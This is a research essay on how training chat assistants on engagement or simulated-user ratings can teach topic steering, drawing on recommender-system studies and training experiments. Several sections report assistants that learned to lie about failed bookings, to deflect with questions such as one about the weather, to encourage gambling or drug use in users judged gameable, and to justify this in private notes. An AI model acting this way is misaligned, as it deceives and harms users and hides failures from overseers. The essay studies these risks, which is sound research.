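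The worked example applies most directly when the reward covers what happens after a reply. Developers can arrange this with a simulated user, as *CollabLLM* does. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the assistant holds a group of complete conversations for each task, and GRPO compares their rewards. Subtracting the group's average still removes the effect of the opening topic, which all the conversations share, but not the effect of a topic that only some of them reached. *MIMESIS* rewards the task, so an assistant would gain nothing by changing the subject to feelings, but it could if the reward were the total number of hearts.

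*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the average rating over a conversation's turns. Averaging removes the advantage longer conversations get from length alone, but keeps the advantage of topics that earn higher ratings. In the worked example, steering averages $0.2n/(n+1)$ per turn and staying averages 0.1, so steering still scores higher when $n$ exceeds 1.

Even a reward based only on the user's next message can be enough to teach an assistant to change the subject. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores a reply by the emotion in the simulated user's next message, compared with the emotion that alternative replies to the same message produced. A reply can score well by solving the user's problem, but it might also score well by cheerfully changing the subject.

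Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, train without simulated users. They log conversations with the current assistant and, for each reply, add up the discounted rewards that followed. They then train a second model to predict this sum from the conversation and the reply. Ordinary single-reply GRPO uses the prediction as its reward, and the cycle repeats with the new assistant. The GRPO step is standard, but the score for a reply like "How have you been feeling lately?" now includes the rewards expected over the next twenty messages. Subtracting the group's average doesn't cancel these expected rewards, because different replies to the same prompt lead to different later conversations.

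Tests on six simulated negotiation games compared the method at $\gamma = 0.9$ with a single-turn version at $\gamma = 0$. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, the average discounted score was 0.70 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.58 at $\gamma = 0$. In a game about sharing camping supplies, the two versions did about equally well. Although nobody specified a strategy, the trained agents in some games learned to reveal their priorities less often and to concede minor points in return for major ones.

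A reward that arrives only at the end can therefore teach conversational tactics. The trained agents finished their conversations sooner, because discounting reduced the value of a delayed deal. A reward for each additional turn would encourage longer conversations. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a similar signal in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelling a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a chosen number of further messages. They used the resulting scores to choose among candidate replies without retraining the chatbot.

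Rewards for whole interactions are now common in training agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes many methods that use them for research, tool use and web tasks, where the reward usually depends on finishing the task. In chat research, *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) trains models for engagement in emotional support and in persuasion for good causes. It suggests that in support conversations, emotional expression is a better sign of engagement than length. This measure is reasonable for a support service, but it would directly reward a general assistant for getting people to talk about their feelings.

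It is much less clear how often companies train consumer chatbots this way. Lambert, who treats single-reply training as the standard, says that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their methods. Nie and colleagues say that how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question. Long conversations are also hard to train on. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect the effect to grow as the methods improve.

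### Selecting data and versions

A developer who keeps the best-rated conversations from a large pool may never compare two replies to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues collect one conversation from each starting point, add up the simulated user's ratings, and train toward the conversations with the highest totals and away from those with the lowest. Because this method doesn't subtract the average rating across replies to the same prompt, extra reward for a topic can determine whether a conversation ends up among the highest or lowest totals.

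If replies to budget questions generally score lower than replies to personal ones, many good budget replies will be grouped with the low-scoring examples. Training then makes plain answers to budget questions less likely and other replies, including changes of subject, more likely. A developer who trains the assistant only to imitate high-scoring replies avoids this problem, but most of those replies will come from personal conversations, and habits learned from them may spread to other topics.

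Scoring whole conversations also rewards changing the subject more directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 budget conversations drift to feelings, and that the high-scoring pile contains 40 of those and 60 of the rest. Conversations that drift then make up 5% of the original set but 40% of the examples the assistant learns to imitate. Choosing the best conversations separately for each prompt wouldn't solve this, because the ones that drifted would still score highest.

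Nie and colleagues use a filter that compares replies to the same prompt and, through its threshold, replies to different prompts. Before applying it, they manage the mix of conversations with constraints and stratified sampling, tracking features such as the user's purpose and conversation length. This limits how far one subject can dominate, though the threshold could skew the mix again.

Developers use retention tests to choose between whole versions of an assistant. Random assignment means that users in both groups bring much the same topics, so those topics should not explain a difference in retention, but topics that the assistant introduces still can. A test lasting a week or a month can also count return visits, which a score for a single reply would miss.

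This kind of selection is slow, however: Nie and colleagues tested only eight new versions between July 2024 and April 2025. Eight decisions can favour a habit that some candidate already has, but they can't build a new one reply by reply. Selection becomes more powerful in the cycle Jiang and colleagues propose, where the conversations logged in each A/B test also train the next version.

### What the KL penalty does

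The KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model, limits some of these routes much more than others. The formula for the best policy multiplies a reply's odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$ when its reward is higher by $\Delta$. Suppose the starting model adds an unneeded personal question to 1% of its replies about budgets. If the question raises the reward by $\beta$, the share rises to 2.7%. It rises to 17% if the increase is $3\beta$, and to 60% if it is $5\beta$.

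*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the penalty makes it impossible to learn a reply to which the starting model gives zero probability. Language models rarely give any reply zero probability, but training that samples sixteen replies per prompt will seldom produce a one-in-a-million reply to reinforce. The starting model asks friendly questions often enough that neither limit does much to keep training from reinforcing them.

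This calculation applies directly when the reward favours something in the reply itself, and a larger $\beta$ then means less steering. The same $\beta$ gives weaker protection if the reward counts later turns. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies the penalty at every step, but steering may require only one unusual reply. Once the user is talking about a rough month, the starting model would talk about it too, so the later turns add reward and hardly any penalty. In the worked example, steering earns $0.1n - 0.1$ more reward than staying on topic. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no further penalty, the share of steering replies would rise from 1% to 1.2% with two turns remaining, and to 31% with twenty.

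The KL penalty does little to stop habits from spreading beyond the training prompts, because developers calculate it only on those prompts. If the prompts include no budget questions, the penalty doesn't measure drift in the answers to budget questions. Simple imitation of selected replies has no KL penalty unless the developer adds one. Even with a penalty, small changes can accumulate over several rounds if each new version becomes the reference for the next. A retention test doesn't use the penalty to choose between candidates, though the penalty may have kept them similar.

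The KL penalty also discourages changes to what the starting model already does. If the example replies taught that model to end every answer with a caring question, a large $\beta$ will help preserve the habit.

### Predictions that separate the routes

The routes predict steering in different places, and different changes to training should reduce it.

| Route | Where steering should appear | What should reduce it |
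|---|---|---|
| Reward for what a reply contains | Even when the conversation is about to end | Scoring each reply against the average for its own topic and tone |
| Habits that spread | Mostly in settings that training barely covered | Adding those settings, with a reward for useful answers |
| Reward for later turns | Early in long conversations, with users likely to follow | Setting $\gamma$ to 0 |
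| Data selected across prompts | After rounds in which the selected data favoured some topics | Keeping the original mix of topics and scoring replies singly |
| Versions selected by retention | In jumps between releases, without a rise during training | Choosing versions by a measure other than retention |

The most informative experiment would train copies of one assistant at several values of $\gamma$, on conversations where it could either keep to the subject or change it, and count the changes. Jiang and colleagues' comparison has this design, but their negotiators had a fixed subject. With the rewards in the worked example, steering should be absent at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ and common at $\gamma = 0.9$. If it were equally common at all three, rewards from later turns would not be the cause. Researchers could then delete the personal question from a sample of budget replies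 and score them again. A drop in the score would mean that the reward model scores replies higher for including the question, while a rise would suggest that the assistant had picked up the habit elsewhere.

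## What recommender systems show

Social media feeds chose topics for people and learned from their reactions long before chatbots did, so they are the closest precedent for topic steering by AI assistants. Researchers have also tested feeds on thousands of real users, often without the platforms' help.

The software behind a feed is a recommender system. When someone opens the app, it collects posts the person might see, predicts how the person would react to each, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical score for post $i$ adds up such predictions:

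$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{user does } k \mid i)$$

The weight $w_k$ is how much the company values reaction $k$. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A photo of a garden that 10% of people like and 0.5% reply to scores 0.15. An angry political post that 2% like and 3% reply to scores 0.32, so the system ranks it first, even though five times as many people like the photo. People's reactions to the posts they see then become training data for later predictions.

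This score covers only the next reaction, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over longer periods, including notable work by YouTube and Meta.

### Changing the user instead of the prediction

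A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a system could change its users by driving some away or altering what the rest like. They call an incentive hidden if the system could gain from such a change but its training method would not lead it to discover this.

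The researchers tested how well incentives stay hidden in a small game where an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced agents that hardly ever did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each copy still trained only on the current round. Copies that had recently cooperated tended to have higher scores at the time of selection.

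This supports the earlier argument that choosing between versions of an assistant by retention can reward changes of subject even if training on single replies does not. It also shows that setting the discount factor to 0 is not a complete safeguard. An agent trained with Q-learning, another common method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without selection between copies. The agent usually repeated its last move, so the algorithm credited its current cooperation with points earned by its earlier cooperation. The same error could occur in training an assistant if it often asked about feelings and received hearts in conversations that its earlier questions had made emotional. Comparing replies to the same prompt should prevent this, because those replies share a history.

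Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article made them more interested in its subject, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, so weaker systems may not find the shortcut of changing their users. The researchers tried moving recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site. They had built the changes in users into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can strengthen them.

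### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that plan ahead. By its definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A system that detects someone's growing interest in politics and recommends more political content is not necessarily tampering.

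Their simulation has five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice.

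The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter trying centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. By then the user had become much keener on left-wing articles, and the recommender switched to showing mainly those. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

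The middle stage resembles the turn spent asking about feelings in the earlier worked example. Given the strongly left-wing user's starting click probabilities, showing seven right-wing articles instead of seven left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If that raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to 75%, the next fifteen left-wing articles get about five more clicks than they would have otherwise.

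Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this strategy with a simple one that recommends at random for the first third of the articles and then keeps to the source with the most clicks per article. The simple strategy earned similar rewards, so the recommender did not need to polarise users deliberately to get good results, yet it learned to do so again each time they retrained it. The comparison is imperfect because the random recommendations include some articles from the opposing side, which also polarise the user a little.

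The simulation shows that an ordinary training method can find such a strategy when one exists, but it can't show how often one exists on a real platform, where there are millions of posts and people's opinions change for many other reasons.

### Estimating and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking for such effects before releasing a recommender. A developer trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how their preferences would develop under the new system. Deciding which changes are unwanted is difficult because people's tastes also change for good reasons. The researchers therefore compare the simulated preferences with those users started with and those they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. They call the changes that occur under random recommendations natural preference shifts.

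They tested the idea on simulated users who all began with similar preferences. Users with certain other preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences. The penalised recommenders were trained on all three values, and the others only on engagement.

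| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Value under starting preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-term recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, which a company might be unwilling to accept. The penalty can also penalise harmless changes, such as a new hobby that random recommendations would not have inspired.

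The penalised long-term recommender did far better on the combined measure even when the researchers trained it on their estimated model of users instead of the true one. But the method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences.

### What engagement ranking promotes

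In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users to study what a real feed was promoting. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from. The researchers expressed differences between the two sets of ratings in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

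The tweets chosen for engagement expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the tweets chosen for engagement. They also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, along with slightly more happiness.

Participants said they wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but the political ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. A chatbot trained on conversation length could likewise increase use while giving some responses that people say they want less.

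Reranking the tweets by participants' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement.

A later study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* followed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), the feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' values. People replied to these posts, which led the system to show them more. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had since cut recommendations of this material to about a tenth.

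It is less clear that anger itself increases engagement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that posts hostile to democracy or the other party got no more engagement than moderate political posts. In the terms used here for chat, the topic was reward-rich and the hostile tone added nothing. The analysis was exploratory, however, and other research, including a field experiment, has found that toxic content increases engagement.

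### Experiments that changed the feed

Milli and colleagues compared posts at one moment, so their study can't show whether a feed changes its users over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in summer 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased their engagement by 0.14 SD and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. The reverse switch had no comparable political effects.

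The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and people who later switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. By the end of the experiment, chronological feeds for people switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than feeds for people who had stayed on the chronological setting. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

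This is good evidence that a feed can influence people, but weaker evidence that rewarding engagement was the reason. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the feed's effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Comparing X's whole algorithm with no algorithm can't separate the effect of rewarding engagement from the effect of those preferences.

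In summer 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Anger reported while scrolling fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. Neither change to the feed significantly affected engagement.

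*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, six-month test of five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The rankings included ones that promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or showed posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, they reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranking had been maximising time on the site, changing it should not have increased use. A company's stated objective is therefore an unreliable guide to what its system has achieved.

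The new rankings also made users' reported experiences slightly worse, mainly when they added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Both interventions may have replaced posts that people valued. Feed users can dislike being redirected toward something better for society, much as ChatGPT users disliked OpenAI's safety routing.

### How much users choose for themselves

The best evidence against blaming the recommender comes from YouTube. Milli and colleagues summarise studies which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Before those studies, journalists and researchers had often suggested that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos.

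*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, a 2023 paper, separates the recommender's influence from the user's. Several automated accounts first watch the same sequence of videos as a real user, so that YouTube has the same information about each. One account then keeps watching what the real user watched, while the others follow fixed rules for choosing among the recommendations. On average, the rule-following accounts watched less partisan material than the real users. The difference was larger for heavy viewers of partisan material, so their own choices must explain much of what they watched.

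The result is strong evidence against the idea that recommendations alone lead ordinary viewers to extreme content. It doesn't rule out every influence, because the shared viewing history may already reflect earlier recommendations, as the accounts people followed on X did. An automated account also has no feelings or opinions that recommendations could change, so tests that use one can't detect a strategy that works by changing people.

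Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election provide more opposing evidence. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. One possible explanation, based on Gauthier and colleagues' result, is that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. The platforms may also differ in their effects.

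Evidence for the mechanism in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is also mixed. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which seeing more content from the other party reduced polarisation and another in which it had the opposite effect. A recommender that tried the simulated strategy on real users might bore them without polarising them.

### From feeds to chat

A feed can promote only posts that somebody has written. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people also learn from ranking what to post, which gradually changes the supply. An assistant writes its own replies, so training changes the supply directly. The assistant can also add a second subject to an answer, whereas a recommender can show a political post only in place of another post.

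Steering is harder in one respect for an assistant than for a feed, because the user has made a request. People open a feed without asking for anything in particular, but someone who asks for a formula will notice if the reply is about something else. The request also gives researchers a baseline. Milli and colleagues had to use a chronological feed to estimate what people would otherwise have seen, whereas a chat log records what the user asked for. This advantage largely disappears on companion apps, where people often want only a conversation.

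Declining a suggestion is easier in a feed than in a chat, because scrolling past a post takes no effort and offends nobody. But a chat user can ask directly for a change of subject, which gives them more control than most feeds do.

An assistant may need much less influence over its users than the simulated recommenders did. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had to work out people's politics from their clicks and then change what they liked before it could benefit. An assistant only has to change the subject of one conversation, and the user may already have mentioned being tired or lonely. Evidence that feeds rarely change people's deeper preferences is therefore only weak evidence that assistants don't steer conversations.

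The methods need some adapting for chat. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' random recommender has no useful counterpart there, because random replies would make no sense. A better comparison would be an assistant that answers each request without suggesting where to go next. Tests that remove a suspected steering habit from an assistant people already use may also understate the habit's effect, because users who have learned to bring their troubles to the assistant may go on doing so after it stops asking about them.

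## Training experiments with simulated or recruited users

In a training experiment, researchers train a chatbot on real or simulated users' reactions and compare its conversations before and after. Unlike a comparison of two finished feeds, this can show a habit forming.

### Rewarding laughter and good moods

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained chatbots using signals in the conversation itself. They put a varied set of small chatbots online for people to chat with about anything they liked. After removing profanities and invalid messages, the researchers had 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They trained new chatbots on this fixed collection so they could check each one before anyone talked to it.

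Users could vote replies up or down, and the researchers used the votes to narrow 30 candidate rewards to eight. Two measured how positive the user's next message sounded and how often it contained laughter such as "ha" or "lol". Two more measured how closely the chatbot's reply resembled the user's message. The other four scored the chatbot's text for positive sentiment, for asking questions, and for avoiding repetition within a reply and across the conversation. The researchers dropped conversation length because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

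The trained chatbots became more polite, cheerful and supportive. A chatbot rewarded only for making users laugh became especially supportive and cheerful, so a reward based on the user's mood changed its tone.

The question reward was easy to exploit because it gave half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. A chatbot trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model asked only questions, including odd ones such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the replies stayed plausible.

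Eighty people recruited online then talked to the chatbots for at least six turns each and rated them on five qualities, for a maximum total of 35. The starting chatbot averaged 16.0. Two versions trained with the penalty averaged 12.2 and 11.3, and the version trained without it averaged 8.7. Yet the two penalised versions increased the behaviour that training rewarded, with users laughing more and sounding more positive than they did with the starting chatbot.

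Diversity dropped the most. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their chatbots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the small training set. This is close to topic steering, but the researchers didn't track topics, and the users had come to chat, so they had no task for the chatbots to draw them away from. The discount factor was also only 0.5, and in the earlier worked example, steering never increased the total discounted reward at that value.

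### Four settings with simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started from a more capable assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. They repeated the following loop:

1. The assistant holds one conversation from each of a fresh set of opening situations, written by another language model.
2. A model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest are dropped.
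4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.
5. The new version of the assistant begins the next round.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which is all that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides. The researchers continued training until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version. They used four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments with about 128,000 openings in all.

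| Setting | Sub-environments | What earns high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, such as gambling and smoking | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the user |
| Booking help | 4, such as flights and hotels | Not mentioning an error | To lie, change the subject or stall |
| Advice on a risky action | 8, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
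| Political questions | 4, from socialist to alt-right | Agreement with the user's politics | To endorse even extreme views |

The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but harmful habits appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In three of the settings, the assistant stayed on the subject the user had raised. It flattered the user's politics, approved of the gambling or made smoking sound safe. These are serious failures, but the assistant changed the subject only in the booking setting.

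### Talking users out of a failed booking

In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error, but the user can't see the tool call or the error. The researchers told the model playing the user that the user doesn't like errors, so honestly reporting the error tended to earn the assistant a low rating.

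The assistant learned three ways to avoid the low rating. It claimed the booking had gone through, asked for more details as though it had not yet tried, or cast doubt on the plan. In one example, it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather.

The assistant's question about the weather is steering in the strict sense. The user wanted a ticket, but the assistant turned the conversation to whether the trip was a good idea, which helped its rating. Few users would approve of the question if they knew the assistant had asked it instead of telling them that the booking had failed.

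Another example shows how such a change of subject can arise. A user planning a trip to Bali says they are worried about mischievous monkeys at the temples, and the assistant reassures them. The flight search then fails. One trained version, which wrote private notes before replying, planned to return to the monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations where the user might meet fewer of them. The untrained model planned to apologise for the error.

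In the earlier worked example, an assistant left an ordinary topic for a rewarding one. Here it left a punished topic, so almost any other subject would do. Switching to the weather would work even if nobody enjoyed discussing it, as long as it received more reward than admitting failure. A deployed assistant might learn the same habit if users gave a thumbs down whenever it couldn't finish a task.

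The instructions made the habit easier to learn. They told the assistant to give users a great experience and that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The tool's error message also told it not to suggest booking. The untrained model had the same instructions, so they can't explain the change by themselves, but training might have been slower to produce it under a plainer prompt. The measure of nudging was also broad, since the judge model counted even an offer of alternatives as mild nudging if the assistant had not mentioned the failure.

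### Learning whom to target

In a further experiment on therapy talk, Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into those who were gameable, meaning that an assistant could get good ratings from them by harmful means, and those who were not. For example, gameable users gave high ratings to a chatbot that approved of their overspending, while the others gave high ratings to one that told them to stop. Each user had a short profile, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

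Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on the same message about a drug relapse from two versions of one man, who differed only in their character traits. The model urged the dependent version to take the drug and helped the other look for alternatives.

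The selection step may help explain why so few users were enough. The thumbs-up group contains 6.25% of conversations. If gameable users account for 2% of all conversations and all of theirs reach that group, they supply about a third of its examples. They would be hard to notice afterwards, because a reviewer who read a hundred conversations at random would expect to find only two of theirs.

The model could identify gameable users without being told they were gullible. In a version where half the users were gameable, the only clue was that those users liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned this distinction faster than the one between gullible and independent users. Liking red is no reason to encourage someone's gambling, so the difference in treatment must have come from the ratings, which makes this the study's clearest evidence that the reward caused the behaviour.

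In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. An assistant could similarly learn which users will follow a change of subject by making a small suggestion and seeing who takes it up.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into every training round. This was not very effective, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

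Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. Three versions of this filter used a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a low threshold. A fourth used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly best.

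In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the bad conversations and let through only fairly mild ones, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. It apparently extrapolated from borderline cases. If slightly more encouraging replies keep earning better ratings, training pushes the model to become even more encouraging.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about the booking but in effect selected for steering, as the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. But it often let through nudges such as a question about the weather, which contain nothing false.

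### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

The researchers also ran public tests on their trained models. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is...". In another, the user asks for comments on a poem, argument or solution, sometimes saying that they like it or wrote it. A third test scores the model's sentence completions for toxicity.

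Training on ratings often left these scores unchanged. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the starting model. The tests include no dependent gamblers or failed bookings, so the learned behaviour had little occasion to appear. Adding safety data improved the scores without reducing the harm in therapy conversations, which could wrongly convince a developer that the problem was solved.

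A judge model did better when it read conversations like those used in training, at least where the harm was obvious. Usually only the developer can run that check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

Asking the model for its reasons would be unreliable. In private notes written before replying, the therapy model almost always presented its harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but caution that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

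### How well simulated users stand in for people

Llama-3-8B is far weaker than current assistants, and the training conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also chose every subject in advance. No simulated user asked for help with a practical task, such as a spreadsheet, that the assistant could have dropped to talk about feelings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would discover reward-rich topics by itself.

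Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. Training repeatedly on real people's ratings would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because only a small minority of real users would need to give feedback that can be gamed. Users may give such feedback because they reward validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or don't know what the assistant did.

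The last reason makes the booking result more plausible than the therapy result, because the booking result doesn't depend on a gullible minority of users. No user can see a hidden tool call, although a traveller without a ticket eventually finds out. A thumbs up given straight after the lie would still count in training, whereas a reward based on next month's visits would probably lower the score for lying. Developers have since used real users' reactions, as in Meta's live test and GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward.

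Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions. This makes it less likely that the simulation results arose only because models were rating models, although misleading an evaluator is not the same as steering a conversation.

Later research gives more reason to be careful with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes growing evidence that ordinary assistants simulate people poorly, because their messages are predictable, cooperative and well structured. In an experiment in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), adding one instruction telling the simulated user to use words like "please" and "sorry" sparingly moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty band and lowered the assistant's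 success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%.

Cooperative simulated users would presumably follow a new subject more often than real people do, so training against them could exaggerate the reward from steering. Better simulators may reduce this problem. *MIMESIS* trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Assistants trained with it did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, even when nine other models played the users in the test. Repeating the booking experiment with such a simulator and a current assistant would be a much stronger test.

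*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a related setting, in which models compete for audiences. It also cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on narrow, unsafe data made models behave harmfully in areas the training didn't cover. This result fits the earlier suggestion that a rewarded habit can spread.

Other evidence suggests that reward isn't to blame for every unwelcome habit. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several model families. The largest increase generally came from fine-tuning on example replies, and later preference-based stages added little or nothing. Validation of the user, for instance, jumped at the fine-tuning stage in every family. These results don't contradict those of Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users may have rewarded flattery far more strongly than ordinary preference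 data does.

### When the aim is in the prompt

Some newer benchmarks test for manipulation without training the models. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping advice and life planning. Each conversation had four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. The assistant's instructions contained a performance target (a "hidden KPI"), a description of the user's weaknesses and an order never to mention the target. A judge model then scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, using the assistant's replies and private reasoning.

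Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of 150, clearly above the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

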